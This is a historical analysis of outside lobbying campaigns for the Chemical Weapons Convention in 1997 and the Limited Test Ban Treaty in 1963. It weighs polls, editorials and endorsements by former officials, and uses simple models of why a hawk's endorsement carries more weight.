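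The supporters' poll got much more attention, largely because Lugar presented it. Its first release, on the anniversary of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, attracted little coverage. Lugar then presented the results in the Senate press gallery, before seventeen journalists and seven television cameras, and the Associated Press carried the story. The White House and the Pentagon passed the figures on. An administration official told Parachini that Helms had dropped some of his demands because of the poll, but this claim is secondhand and comes from the side negotiating with Helms.

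Neither poll measured how much voters cared. Moore reported that some undecided senators had told him their constituents didn't care about the treaty. He agreed that this was mostly true and concluded that a senator could safely vote no. A supporter could have argued that a yes vote was safe too, since indifferent voters wouldn't punish it either.

### Editorials, faxes and postcards

In 1996, articles against the treaty dominated the opinion pages just before the vote. From January 1997 the National Security News Service, a nonprofit that supplied journalists with material, tried to prevent a repeat. It sent more than 800 information packets to editorial writers and followed up with hundreds of telephone calls. By its count, 102 newspapers published 171 editorials for the treaty, and nine published 17 against it. Its staff sent each senator the editorials from the senator's home state.

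Many officials told Parachini that the editorials were among outside groups' most important contributions. The ten-to-one ratio overstates the packets' effect, because some editors would have supported the treaty without receiving a packet.

Gaffney's centre also sent 26 faxes in this second campaign, and the task force sent 18, each two pages long, to about 700 offices in the Senate, the administration and the press. The task force used some of its faxes to correct Gaffney's claims but left them unanswered in others, because answering every claim would have drawn attention to his arguments. When reporters called to ask which side was right about a detail, Parachini usually sent them to one of the treaty's negotiators or an independent expert.

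The White House had no such service in 1996 and started one in February 1997, after outside groups had repeatedly urged it to. At least seven of its news sheets used endorsements, articles or poll results those groups had produced. Parachini claimed only that the task force's faxes had cancelled out the effect of Gaffney's. Even that would have been an improvement on 1996, when Senate offices had the impression that only the treaty's opponents felt strongly about it.

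Ordinary citizens also wrote in larger numbers. The Council for a Livable World and 20/20 Vision, a group that organised local activists, sent activists 27,000 postcards that explained the treaty and encouraged them to write to their senators. The number of letters that resulted may have been much smaller. Working Assets, a telephone company that marketed itself to socially conscious customers, asked hundreds of thousands of them to contact their representatives. More than 30,000 sent the Senate a message, an average of about 300 per senator.

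The campaign also tried almost every other medium. Another group booked treaty supporters on at least 72 talk radio programmes. On 18 March, two days before the anniversary of the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, more than a hundred people in gas masks gathered on the steps of the Capitol. The organisers had contacted hundreds of news outlets about the day's events but got only modest coverage. An online magazine, *Intellectual Capital*, let its readers vote on the treaty. Opponents led at first, but the task force asked its member organisations to send people to the site, and the final result was 72 percent in favour. Parachini found this surprisingly close to the Senate's own vote, but the poll was a very poor predictor because either side could fill it with its own members.

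Some smaller efforts answered specific objections to the treaty. Several environmental groups had threatened to oppose it because the US Army planned to burn its chemical weapons, and Paul Walker of Global Green persuaded environmentalists to sign a statement in favour. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Citizens’ Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) had urged senators to oppose any treaty that put protections against searches without a warrant at risk. Supporters replied with a letter from prominent legal scholars and practitioners. Supporters had no time for more hearings on the constitutional questions, and Senate Judiciary Committee staff told Parachini that this letter had dissuaded Helms from holding them.

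### Who spoke for business

Opponents could not deny that the CMA supported the treaty, so they argued that the association did not represent most businesses. Their best evidence was a letter from the National Federation of Independent Business, which had more than 600,000 members. On 9 September 1996 the federation wrote of its "serious concern" that the treaty might bring small firms new regulation and foreign inspectors. Lott described the letter to the Senate the same day. Opponents were soon saying that the federation opposed the treaty.

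In February 1997 Dan Danner, a vice president of the federation, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was "100% incorrect" and that the federation now believed its members would not be affected. Although he did not endorse the treaty, the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention put his words at the top of its sheet of business supporters. Both sides had now claimed a cautious lobby as an ally. Smithson believed that senators who were not following closely never heard the correction and still thought small business opposed the treaty.

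Lists of affected companies caused similar confusion. In a statement printed in the Congressional Record for 1 May 1997, a week after the vote, Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona said 3,000 to 8,000 companies would be affected, and many outside the chemical industry would have to open their books to inspectors. He named Quaker Oats, Maxwell House and Stroh's Brewery, among others. Most of the affected companies had to file only the short annual form, and beer was exempt.

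Other opponents attacked the industry's motives. On 26 February 1997 the Center for Security Policy announced that the CMA had held a fund-raiser for Lott the night before. The Center called it "inconceivable" that the event could make him ignore his doubts about the treaty, then asked the association to stop putting senators in compromising positions. Krepon and colleagues reply that another organisation had hosted the event and that only one CMA lobbyist had attended. Even so, the accusation gave Lott a reason to keep his distance from the industry, since a yes vote might now look bought.

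In April Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher and former presidential candidate, suggested to the Foreign Relations Committee that the industry's exports amounted to "blood money" and helped spread chemical weapons. He was also running radio advertisements against the treaty.

Each side thought the other had more money. Gaffney's centre said the CMA was reportedly spending millions of dollars on its campaign, while Krepon wrote that supporters often felt outspent and that foundations gave generously to groups opposed to arms control.

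The industry's stance gave supporters a simple answer in the Senate to warnings that the treaty would hurt business. The Congressional Record (1997) for 23 April shows Kerry objecting that opponents kept predicting disaster for companies that had "signed off" on the treaty. He said that Joseph Biden's state of Delaware depended heavily on the chemical business, yet none of its chemical companies had complained to Biden. Opponents repeated their $200 million estimate of the yearly cost, but without the support of the main trade association for the companies that inspectors would visit most often.

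### The last week

On 17 April Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, announced that the Senate would vote within a week. Later that day the Senate voted 53 to 44 to pass Kyl's bill, which set penalties for possessing or using chemical weapons. Senators could use the bill as political cover, although it would not have destroyed any other country's stockpile. Moore told them that voting for it would protect them from the charge of favouring poison gas if they then voted against the treaty. The bill could also make a yes vote on the treaty easier, since a senator who had backed the Republican leaders' bill would have less need to prove his loyalty. Eagle Forum (1997), a conservative group, had appealed to that loyalty on 9 April by asking its readers whether or not they had elected a Republican Senate.

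Supporters could count on all 45 Democrats, so they needed 22 of the 55 Republicans to reach 67 votes. A White House tally published in *Roll Call* on 21 April listed only eight Republicans as firmly in favour, for a total of 53 votes. Parachini gives a figure of 56 for the next day but doesn't explain how he reached it. Three more senators may have committed, or he may have used a looser definition of firm support.

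| Republicans in the White House tally | Number |
|---|---|
| Firmly for the treaty | 8 |
| Leaning for | 11 |
| Undecided | 12 |
| Leaning against | 10 |
| Not in the published figures, presumably firmly against | 14 |

With three days left, supporters were fourteen votes short, and both Daschle and Moore put the treaty's chances at about even. If the eleven senators leaning towards the treaty stayed with it, supporters needed only three of the twelve undecided. If the ten leaning against it held and the fourteen missing from the tally were firm opponents, opponents needed ten of those twelve to block the treaty. Supporters therefore had the easier task, provided that the senators who were leaning didn't all move together. That was a risk, partly because several Republicans had told Clinton they were waiting to see what Lott did.

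Twenty-nine Republicans voted for the treaty and 26 against. It received 74 votes in total, seven more than supporters needed. All the Republican leaders except Lott voted no, as did the chairmen of the committees on foreign relations, armed services and intelligence.

Amendments also threatened the treaty. Opponents proposed five conditions, each of which would have made it impossible for the United States to take part, according to an article by the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, in the Congressional Record. Any of them could pass with a simple majority. Two failed by only 56 votes to 44. One would have barred inspectors from certain countries, and the other would have required the president to certify high confidence that the United States could detect cheating. Either would have passed if seven senators had changed sides, while defeating the treaty itself would have taken eight.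 Vice President Al Gore went to the Capitol that evening partly in case he had to break a tie.

### What made the difference

Several things had changed since September, and they changed at about the same time.

| | September 1996 | April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the chemical industry | Yes | Yes |
| Lugar writing to colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Presidential election campaign | Yes | No |
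| Date on which the treaty would take effect | Not yet fixed | 29 April 1997 |
| President and cabinet campaigning | Very little | Yes |
| Large concessions to Helms and Lott | No | Yes |
| Organised campaign by outside groups | Small | Large |

The end of the election campaign probably helped the treaty a good deal. Republicans no longer had to worry that a yes vote would help Clinton beat Dole, and Dole himself endorsed the treaty the day before the vote.

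The deadline is an equally strong explanation. The Senate had also set a date for a vote in 1996, but missing it would have had no particular consequence. After Hungary ratified the treaty at the end of October, it was certain to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. Krepon thought that only this fixed date had made the White House pay attention. Gaffney's centre called the deadline artificial and said the administration had encouraged Hungary to ratify to put pressure on the Senate. If so, that may have been the administration's most effective lobbying. The date also helped opponents, because a president in a hurry will make more concessions to win votes.

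Clinton called for ratification of the treaty in his State of the Union address on 4 February 1997, and his new secretaries of state and defence promoted it on television. At the White House on 4 April, he thanked guests who included a former Republican secretary of state (Clinton 1997, *Remarks Calling for the Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). By mid-April he was telephoning senators.

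Parachini gives outside groups part of the credit for this effort. He says some of Clinton's political advisers still doubted in early March that the treaty mattered, and that the editorials and the poll helped change their minds. Clinton, however, had already spoken to Congress more than three weeks before Lugar released the poll, so outside groups may have persuaded the White House to do more, but they did not start the effort.

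Clinton also made large concessions to win the vote. He agreed to merge three foreign policy agencies into the State Department, as Helms had long demanded, in a plan more drastic than a bill he had vetoed a year earlier. He gave the Foreign Relations Committee a say in how the country would repay its debts to the United Nations, and he submitted changes to two other arms control treaties for the Senate's approval. The White House denied that any of this was a trade, though Berger told reporters, "If I were sitting where you were, I wouldn't believe it." The Senate attached 28 agreed conditions to its consent, so hesitant Republicans could point to improvements even though the treaty's text had not changed.

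At least one outside group, Business Executives for National Security, was happy to accept State Department reform as part of a deal on the treaty. The group had recruited retired commanders to support the treaty, and on 23 April its Thomas McInerney and Stanley Weiss published an article urging Clinton and Helms to reach a deal. They argued that the department needed reform anyway.

These concessions better explain why the Senate held a vote than how it voted. Helms, who gained the most, voted no. Lott announced on the final afternoon that he would vote yes, after Clinton had promised in writing that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries used two of its articles as a pretext for spreading chemical weapons. Krepon thought that the treaty would probably have failed without Lott, while Smithson, in the same volume, thought he had little influence on the result.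 Several senators reported that Lott had not lobbied them, which fits Smithson's view, but other Republicans told Clinton that they were waiting for Lott, which fits Krepon's. Lott's silence may have mattered more than his vote, since it left his party free to split.

Biden said the treaty would not have passed without Lugar and John McCain, an Arizona Republican. Lugar sent colleagues seventeen letters explaining its details in 1997, and Smithson believed that he swung several votes. But he had also sent five letters on a single day in September 1996, three days before the withdrawal. His expertise was probably necessary to win over other Republicans, but it can't explain why only the second attempt succeeded.

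The evidence that outside groups changed votes is weaker. Krepon and colleagues do not name a senator who switched because of an editorial, a fax or a postcard. Parachini complained that reporters had described the campaign as a contest between Clinton, Lott and Helms, and that officials described it similarly. Later accounts are not all independent either. Tucker (2011) reviewed the episode for the National Defense University in *U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, but he had written newspaper articles supporting the treaty during the campaign.

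Moore's account is useful because he wanted the treaty to fail. The day before the vote, he listed six reasons that undecided senators had given him for leaning towards yes. Two were that they wanted to get "the arms control establishment" off their backs and that critics would accuse them of favouring poison gas. These suggest that the outside campaign had made a no vote uncomfortable. Other senators told him they weren't interested in foreign policy or thought the treaty could do no harm, reasons that owed less to lobbying. None of the six mentioned the chemical industry or the generals, but Moore had picked reasons he thought he could refute. Smithson, who visited Republican offices in the same days, found senators especially attentive to both groups.

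The CMA's support made it harder for opponents to block the treaty. They warned for months about paperwork, costs and stolen trade secrets, but finished eight votes short of a blocking third. If the CMA had given the same warnings, Kerry could not have answered them by pointing to the industry, and Republicans still undecided in the last week would have had a respectable reason to vote no.

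## The citizens' committee for the 1963 test ban

In 1997 outside groups spent months urging the White House to campaign for the chemical weapons treaty, but in 1963 President John F. Kennedy himself helped to set up the outside campaign for the Limited Test Ban Treaty. His negotiators had agreed with Britain and the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground. To win support for the treaty, Kennedy worked with the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, a private group led by the magazine editor Norman Cousins. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. Polls from that summer show that most Americans already wanted a test ban, although one popular account credits the committee with turning a hostile public around in little over a month.

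### Cousins, SANE and fallout

Cousins edited the *Saturday Review*, a magazine of the arts and public affairs, and had campaigned against nuclear weapons since the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo started a long public argument about fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear explosions spread. In 1957 Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE. *Looking Back*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes the group's first newspaper advertisement, which Cousins wrote and 48 prominent Americans signed. The advertisement called on all countries to suspend nuclear tests immediately. In a more frightening statement, quoted in Time's *The Atom*, SANE warned that tests already held would leave thousands of babies malformed.

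Many Americans worried about fallout but still wanted their country to keep testing. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis that draws on more than 500 opinion surveys, found that people treated an American halt and a joint halt with the Soviet Union as separate questions. Two Gallup polls reprinted in the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* show the difference. In April 1957, 64 percent said the United States should agree to stop if all other nations did, including Russia. A year later, Gallup asked whether the United States should stop but didn't mention other countries, and 28 percent said yes. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, between the two polls, which may explain part of the drop, but Graham found the same split in polls throughout the period.

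Cousins had helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, to campaign against testing, but Stevenson failed to make clear that he expected the Soviet Union to stop as well. President Eisenhower, who had seen confidential State Department polls on the subject, attacked the idea as a one-sided concession.

SANE's own case for a ban broadened beyond fallout. *A Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Now* (1961), a pamphlet by the National Committee for Sane Nuclear Policy, listed reducing fallout fourth among a ban's advantages, after progress on disarmament, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries and preventing their use in small wars. In it, SANE urged American organisations to start building the public support a treaty would need in the Senate. It also rejected a "half-treaty" that would ban tests in the atmosphere but only the larger ones underground.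 Two years later, SANE's co-chairman was campaigning for a treaty that put no limit on the size of underground tests.

By then Cousins had also become a go-between. In December 1962 he visited the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at the request of Pope John XXIII, and carried Kennedy's assurance that he wanted a test ban. The negotiations then stalled over how many inspections each side would allow, and Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963. After they had talked for six hours, Khrushchev accepted that the dispute had been an honest misunderstanding, but said that the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins proposed a conciliatory speech, and Kennedy gave one at American University in Washington on 10 June. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, used a draft by Cousins to prepare it.

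Wittner takes Khrushchev's words from Cousins's memoir, *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972), so they depend on Cousins's memory, and he had a stake in the story. The speech is better documented, because Cousins's letter of 30 April 1963 proposing it survives in Sorensen's papers.

### A president and his private campaign

Graham dates the start of the lobbying to October 1962, when Cousins began organising some thirty groups that favoured arms control. In the spring of 1963 a private survey of senators found that a ban on all tests, including underground ones, would fall ten votes short. The groups' publicity did not stress until late spring that a treaty would bind the Soviet Union too. Most people had favoured such a ban since the 1950s, but Graham thinks the campaigners found the right message by luck, since they had not studied the polls.

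Kennedy met members of the Citizens Committee on 7 August, two days after the three governments signed the treaty in Moscow, and secretly recorded the conversation. According to the Miller Center's *Meetings*, a catalogue of White House tapes, he thanked them for helping to sway public opinion, and they described their work so far and discussed a coming advertising campaign. A nearby jackhammer drowned out much of the discussion. The writer James Douglass, quoted in Common Dreams (2013), says the president told the organisers that they were taking on a very tough job and had his total support.

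The committee's members included business executives, union representatives, religious leaders, scientists and Nobel prize winners. Large peace organisations also belonged, but there were good reasons not to give them a prominent role. SANE's endorsement was so predictable that a doubtful senator would learn little from it. The pollster Louis Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, warned that Americans did not hold a "ban the bomb, at any price" philosophy. About a quarter of the public approved of a ban only on conditions, such as inspections or proof that the Russians would keep their word. A company president or a bishop could appeal to those people more easily than someone who had spent six years marching against the bomb. Cousins himself did much of his work for the committee behind the scenes.

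The Federation of American Scientists, a separate group that supported the treaty, applied the same reasoning to letters. Around the beginning of August, its chairman, Robert Wilson, asked members in *Nuclear Test Ban Special* to have people write to their senators, "especially business men on their business letterheads." He particularly wanted letters from people who had never written to a senator before. He also asked members to have local ministers discuss the test ban on Sundays and urge their congregations to write. Wilson wanted this done quickly because he believed about thirty doubtful senators were waiting to hear from their constituents.

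The White House concentrated on senators, generals and witnesses. On 5 August, according to the Miller Center, Kennedy discussed who should testify to the Foreign Relations Committee to offset expected criticism from Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. Graham reports that the administration encouraged senators to represent the United States at the signing in Moscow but refused to let Stevenson attend, although he was by then Kennedy's ambassador to the United Nations. Voters associated Stevenson with a one-sided halt to testing, so keeping him at home served the same purpose as keeping SANE in the background.

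The committee worked mainly to persuade the public through advertisements, letters and broadcasts, and Cousins debated Teller on television several times. But Cousins also met congressional leaders, Kennedy and Kennedy's staff to plan the campaign. In the Council for Livable World's *Building on Our Gains for CTBT and Remembering* (2009), one lobbyist recalled working with both Cousins and Hubert Humphrey, a Democratic senator who had long wanted a test ban. The Democratic National Committee helped with publicity by reprinting the poll by Harris, who also had Kennedy as a client.

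### Did 80 percent of the public oppose the treaty?

Ken Butigan, who directs a nonviolence organisation, wrote in Common Dreams that polls in August 1963 showed 80 percent of the public against the treaty. He says the committee reversed this in a little over a month, with 80 percent in favour by the time of the vote. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* makes the milder claim that Kennedy convinced "a fearful public and a divided Senate."

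Butigan cites no poll, and the polls of the time contradict him. Of the percentages below, those for July come from Harris's column, and Graham collected the rest.

| Date | Pollster and question | For | Against | Unsure or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 8 July 1963 | Harris: attitude towards a test ban agreement with the Russians | 73 | 17 | 10 |
| August 1963 | Gallup: should the Senate "vote approval of this ban, or not?" | 63 | 17 | 20 |
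| October 1963 | Iowa Poll: favour or oppose the United States signing the treaty | 69 | 13 | 18 |
| December 1963 | University of Michigan: was signing generally a good idea or a bad idea | 64 | 17 | 17 |

Gallup asked only the 77 percent of people who had heard or read about the treaty, and Michigan asked only the 73 percent who had. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers gives slightly different figures for Gallup's August poll: 61 percent for, 18 percent against and 21 percent with no opinion. By either set of figures, about 13 or 14 percent of all adults had heard of the treaty and opposed it. Even if everyone who had not heard of it or had no opinion was secretly against it, opposition would have been only slightly more than half.

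*Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) reports a similar level of opposition from a survey by Michigan's Survey Research Center, with 13.6 percent of men and 12.5 percent of women against the treaty. Almost half the women and a fifth of the men had no opinion or had not heard of it.

The 80 percent figure may have started as a count of letters to Congress. If so, it could be accurate for the letters and still be a poor measure of public opinion, because people who write to politicians are unusually interested or angry. In 1956 most of those who wrote to Stevenson and the White House about testing supported Stevenson's proposal, while polls showed that most of the public rejected it. The 1963 letters could easily have been skewed the other way, since the treaty's opponents had more reason to write once the government had signed it. That would also explain why the committee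 and the scientists worked so hard to produce letters, because a senator without a poll of his own state might have judged opinion there by his mail.

The claim that 80 percent supported the treaty by late September is easier to believe. Graham writes that the polls released during the Senate's deliberations ranged from "consensus" to "virtual unanimity", his label for support of 80 percent or more. Harris polled again in September. Even if he found 80 percent, support had risen only seven points since July, and part of that rise may have come from relief that the government had reached an agreement. The other polls show no surge. Among people who had heard of the treaty, support was about the same in December as in August.

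Harris published his poll results on 8 July, a week before the talks in Moscow opened, so Kennedy's party had evidence of public support before there was a treaty. Graham is therefore wrong to say that pollsters began to uncover the depth of that support only after the negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

### The opposition outside government

Graham mentions that interest groups formed to fight the treaty but does not name them. Teller was the best-known opponent outside government. The opponents' most promising argument was that the Soviets would cheat, the reason given by 15 of the 17 percent who opposed a ban in Harris's July poll. Fallout was a much less useful argument for the treaty's supporters than SANE's early advertising might suggest. Only 10 percent of Harris's respondents gave it as their reason for approving.

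The Federation of American Scientists prepared its members for arguments about cheating. Some critics suggested that the Soviet Union could explode a bomb in deep space and hide it behind a shield containing lead dust. The federation replied that such a test might cost around $100 million, could well fail, and would probably be less useful than a smaller underground test, which the treaty allowed. Critics also feared that the ban would prevent the United States from developing a defence against missiles. The federation answered that engineers could develop the defensive warheads through underground tests, and that telling a real incoming warhead from a decoy was much harder than building the explosive.

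Members could then demand airtime for these answers. On 26 July the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio and television stations, had reaffirmed that a station broadcasting one view on an important public issue must offer similar opportunities to people with other views. Wilson's newsletter printed the rule so that members could show it to station managers who had given airtime to the treaty's opponents.

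By September, outside pressure had become intense enough to annoy the Senate's leaders. On 19 September the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, objected in *Comments on Senators' Decisions on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that columnists, cartoonists and organisations were questioning the integrity of senators on both sides. Although the treaty had stirred controversy across the country for two months, *Time* reported that only eight senators were present when the debate opened.

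### What the committee changed

Officials travelling with Kennedy predicted the result almost exactly before he met the committee. NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*, a dispatch of 29 July, reported their forecast of at least 80 votes in favour, perhaps 83, and a hard core of about 20 against. After eight weeks of advertisements, letters and debates, the treaty got 80 votes. Fifteen of those senators would have had to change sides to defeat it. Some of them had committed themselves early. Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas announced his support on 2 August, five days before Kennedy met the committee, in a speech carried by more than a hundred radio stations and printed in the Texas Observer's *The Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

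The forecast might have been partly bluff, because senators are more likely to join a side they expect to win. The Federation of American Scientists was less confident. At about the same time, it listed about 20 senators as probable opponents and another 24 as needing "encouragement", though it said it had included anyone about whom there was the slightest doubt. On that list, the treaty had roughly 56 safe votes, and opponents could have blocked it by winning 14 of the 24. If the scientists' count was closer to the truth, the committee needed to keep doubtful senators from drifting away in August. Its success in doing so would be hard to detect afterwards, because the final vote looks the same as the early forecast.

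Other people were also trying to persuade the same senators. On 9 July, in a tape described by the JFK Library (2007), Kennedy discussed the opposition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. By 12 August the chiefs had prepared a statement that raised concerns but supported the treaty, according to a document listed in the Office of the Historian's *August 1963*. Kennedy had promised them safeguards, including more underground testing and a standing ability to resume atmospheric tests. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, was on the scientists' list of doubtful senators but later supported the treaty, which made a yes vote safer for other Republicans. Former President Eisenhower also backed it. Graham says most accounts attribute the victory to Kennedy's success in winning over such people.

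Senators' explanations fit that view better than they fit the idea of a popular uprising against fallout. One senator, in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), pointed out that all but one of the witnesses before the committee believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. Yarborough told Texans to view the agreement with "cautious optimism". These arguments are about security and owe more to the hearings than to constituents' letters. But few senators would admit that an advertisement had changed their minds, so their speeches probably understate the effect of public pressure.

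Graham's explanation gives the public a large role and the committee a small one. Twenty-three senators had regularly opposed Kennedy on related issues, and they needed only about a dozen more to defeat the treaty. He argues that when the polls came out, these senators saw no political benefit in an all-out fight. A Minnesota poll from August partly supports this. When asked what would help or hurt Kennedy in the 1964 election, 10 percent of respondents named the treaty as a vote winner and 1 percent as a vote loser. But the poll covered only one state and concerned Kennedy's prospects rather than the senators', and Graham had set out to prove that public opinion shapes arms control.

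If he is right, the committee's main achievement was to make existing support visible. Senators who saw mostly hostile letters might not have believed polls showing support for the treaty. Letters from local businessmen, sermons, and advertisements signed by familiar names would have made the polls more credible and made it politically safer for cautious senators to vote yes.

Historians who admire Cousins give him more credit than this. Wittner calls his role in bringing about the treaty critical and attributes the Senate's approval to the committee, the administration's lobbying and strong anti-nuclear feeling. History on the Net's *A Stuttering, Nebbish Magazine Editor*, which introduces an interview with Cousins's biographer Allen Pietrobon, goes much further, crediting Cousins with writing the American University speech and suggesting that he may have averted nuclear war. Wittner says,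 more cautiously, that Sorensen drew on Cousins's draft. Graham, by contrast, covers Cousins's coalition in a footnote.

Judging the diplomacy and the Senate campaign separately resolves much of the disagreement. Wittner quotes Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, as saying that Cousins's April meeting with Khrushchev "helped to make history". He also quotes the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger, who doubted that the State Department would ever have proposed the American University speech. Both remarks are about how the treaty came to exist, so neither is evidence that the Citizens Committee won votes for it in the Senate, where the case for Cousins's influence is weaker.

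Knowing more about public opinion might have mattered more before the negotiations than after them. Several of Kennedy's advisers believed he regretted settling for a limited ban once he learned how popular arms control was. Public support alone might not have secured a full ban, since the Soviet Union resisted inspections and many senators were opposed. Testing moved underground, where weapons designers continued their work so successfully that a later writer in The New York Review of Books called the treaty "a bonanza for the military". In 1999 the Senate held its first vote on a treaty to end underground tests as well, and rejected it.

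## Former officials of both parties

Citizens' committees can show senators that a treaty is popular, but former defence secretaries, generals and national security advisers are better judges of whether it is safe than bishops and company presidents. Their support means most when a senator expected them to oppose the treaty, because they served presidents of the other party or have a record of distrusting such agreements. In 1996 and 1997 both sides in the debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention enlisted such officials. In 2010 supporters of New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, enlisted even more, but two thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed it.

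### Why a surprising endorsement counts for more

Suppose a senator thinks a treaty is as likely to be unsafe as safe. An arms control group would endorse 98 percent of safe treaties and 95 percent of unsafe ones. A hawk, someone who generally trusts military strength more than agreements with rivals, would endorse 60 percent of safe treaties and 10 percent of unsafe ones. After an endorsement, the senator can update the odds that the treaty is safe:

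new odds = old odds × (chance of endorsement if safe ÷ chance of endorsement if unsafe)

The group's endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.03, which raises the probability from 50 to 51 percent. The hawk's endorsement multiplies them by six, which raises the probability from 50 to 86 percent. If the hawk declines to endorse the treaty, even by staying silent, the probability falls to 31 percent. With these invented figures, a campaign would gain far more from one hawk's endorsement than from another arms control group's.

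Political scientists have mostly applied this reasoning to national leaders. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) reviews the research on why hawks such as Richard Nixon, who visited China in 1972, can find it easier to make peace. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders do. When a dove seeks an agreement, voters can't easily tell whether the moment is right or the dove would have wanted one anyway. They have less reason to doubt a hawk who seeks one.

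Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, adapted the argument to arms control in the Senate. In their mathematical model, the president and a specialist senator both know whether the rival country will keep its side of the bargain, but the senator whose vote decides the outcome does not. Everyone weighs military strength against other uses of the country's resources:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

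Here m is the share of resources that the country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much a person values international power relative to everything else. Hawks have a high g. Imagine a treaty that would cut the American share from 0.20 to 0.15 and the rival's from 0.16 to 0.09. For a hawk with a g of 1 and a dove with a g of 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
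|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| Dove | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The hawk prefers the treaty only if the rival complies, while the dove prefers it even if the rival cheats, because the dove values the savings more than the lost power. An undecided senator therefore learns nothing about the rival when a president this dovish signs the treaty, but can infer from an informed hawk's support that the rival will probably comply.

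A president can also win a hawk's support through concessions, for example by promising to spend more on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues argue that the endorsement remains informative even when everyone knows about the deal, because a hawk would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Other senators can therefore judge the treaty by the size of the concession. That is a lot to expect of senators, who would need to know roughly what the hawk would have demanded in each case.

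Former officials fit this model less well than senators do. A member of the Armed Services Committee may know nearly as much as the president about a rival's forces, but a defence secretary who left office twenty years ago may have seen no recent intelligence. Former officials do have experience, and often a reputation for caution.

Former officials also risk less than senators by supporting a treaty. After Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, voted for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, the conservative activist Paul Weyrich wrote in an open letter that he no longer considered Lott a friend. Krepon and colleagues report that another group handed out buttons reading "Lott for Sale". A retired official who endorses the other party's treaty may lose friends, and perhaps a future appointment, but doesn't have to face voters. Former officials are therefore easier to recruit than senators,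 though their endorsements are weaker evidence of conviction.

A senator who has already decided to vote yes and only wants political cover needs an endorsement from someone critics at home respect. It matters little whether that endorsement came as a surprise.

### Rival lists in 1996 and 1997

On 9 September 1996, five days before the Senate's deadline for voting on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Ronald Reagan's former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, met senators to urge them to reject it. He brought a list of more than fifty former Reagan and Bush administration officials who opposed the treaty. According to Krepon and colleagues, some were almost unknown, but the list also included Dick Cheney, another former defence secretary, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations.

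The White House sent John Holum to answer Weinberger. Holum ranked below Weinberger, and senators would learn little from his support for the treaty because he headed an arms control agency. Amy Smithson says Weinberger presented the list to senators at the meeting, while John Parachini says it accompanied a letter that Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, sent to Lott two days later. Both accounts may be right. Parachini admits that endorsements from the leaders of arms control groups could not match the list.

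The following year Business Executives for National Security, a group of company leaders interested in defence, set out to fill the gap. Its new president, Thomas McInerney, was a retired Air Force general who had served in the Gulf War and knew many other retired officers. He and a colleague, Erik Pages, persuaded senior commanders to back the treaty, with some help from Michael Krepon. On 4 April 1997 the White House announced the support of seventeen of them, led by Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, responded with his own list of people who opposed it.

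Admiral Wesley McDonald and General Merrill McPeak, who had signed the opponents' letter in September, now signed the commanders' letter to President Clinton. Edward Rowny, a retired Army general, had also signed against the treaty in 1996, but on 9 April he testified for it. Rowny was not an enthusiast for arms control. He had represented the Joint Chiefs in the talks on SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and Kreps and colleagues record that he resigned on the eve of the 1979 summit where the two countries signed it.

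Only three of the more than fifty people were converts, but a convert is more persuasive than an ordinary signatory. Each had moved from the opponents' list to the supporters' side, so nobody could accuse them of favouring every treaty. Opponents could reply that the treaty's text had not changed since September, so the converts must have been wrong on one of the two occasions.

The best-known civilians remained divided. In March Weinberger, James Schlesinger and Donald Rumsfeld, all former defence secretaries under Republican presidents, published an article against the treaty, and on 8 April they opened Helms's hearings. James Baker, the first President Bush's secretary of state, and Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Gerald Ford and Bush, supported it. Senators could therefore cite an experienced Republican in support of either vote.

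Supporters had a clearer advantage among retired commanders. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led American forces in the Gulf War, said in January that he did not want to be associated with "thugs" such as the governments of Libya and North Korea, which were also outside the treaty. John Hilley, a White House aide, handed out a fax of Schwarzkopf's remarks around the Senate. Smithson writes that the opinions of Powell, Schwarzkopf and others helped convince a number of senators, who wanted to know whether the treaty would improve national security, but she does not name the senators.

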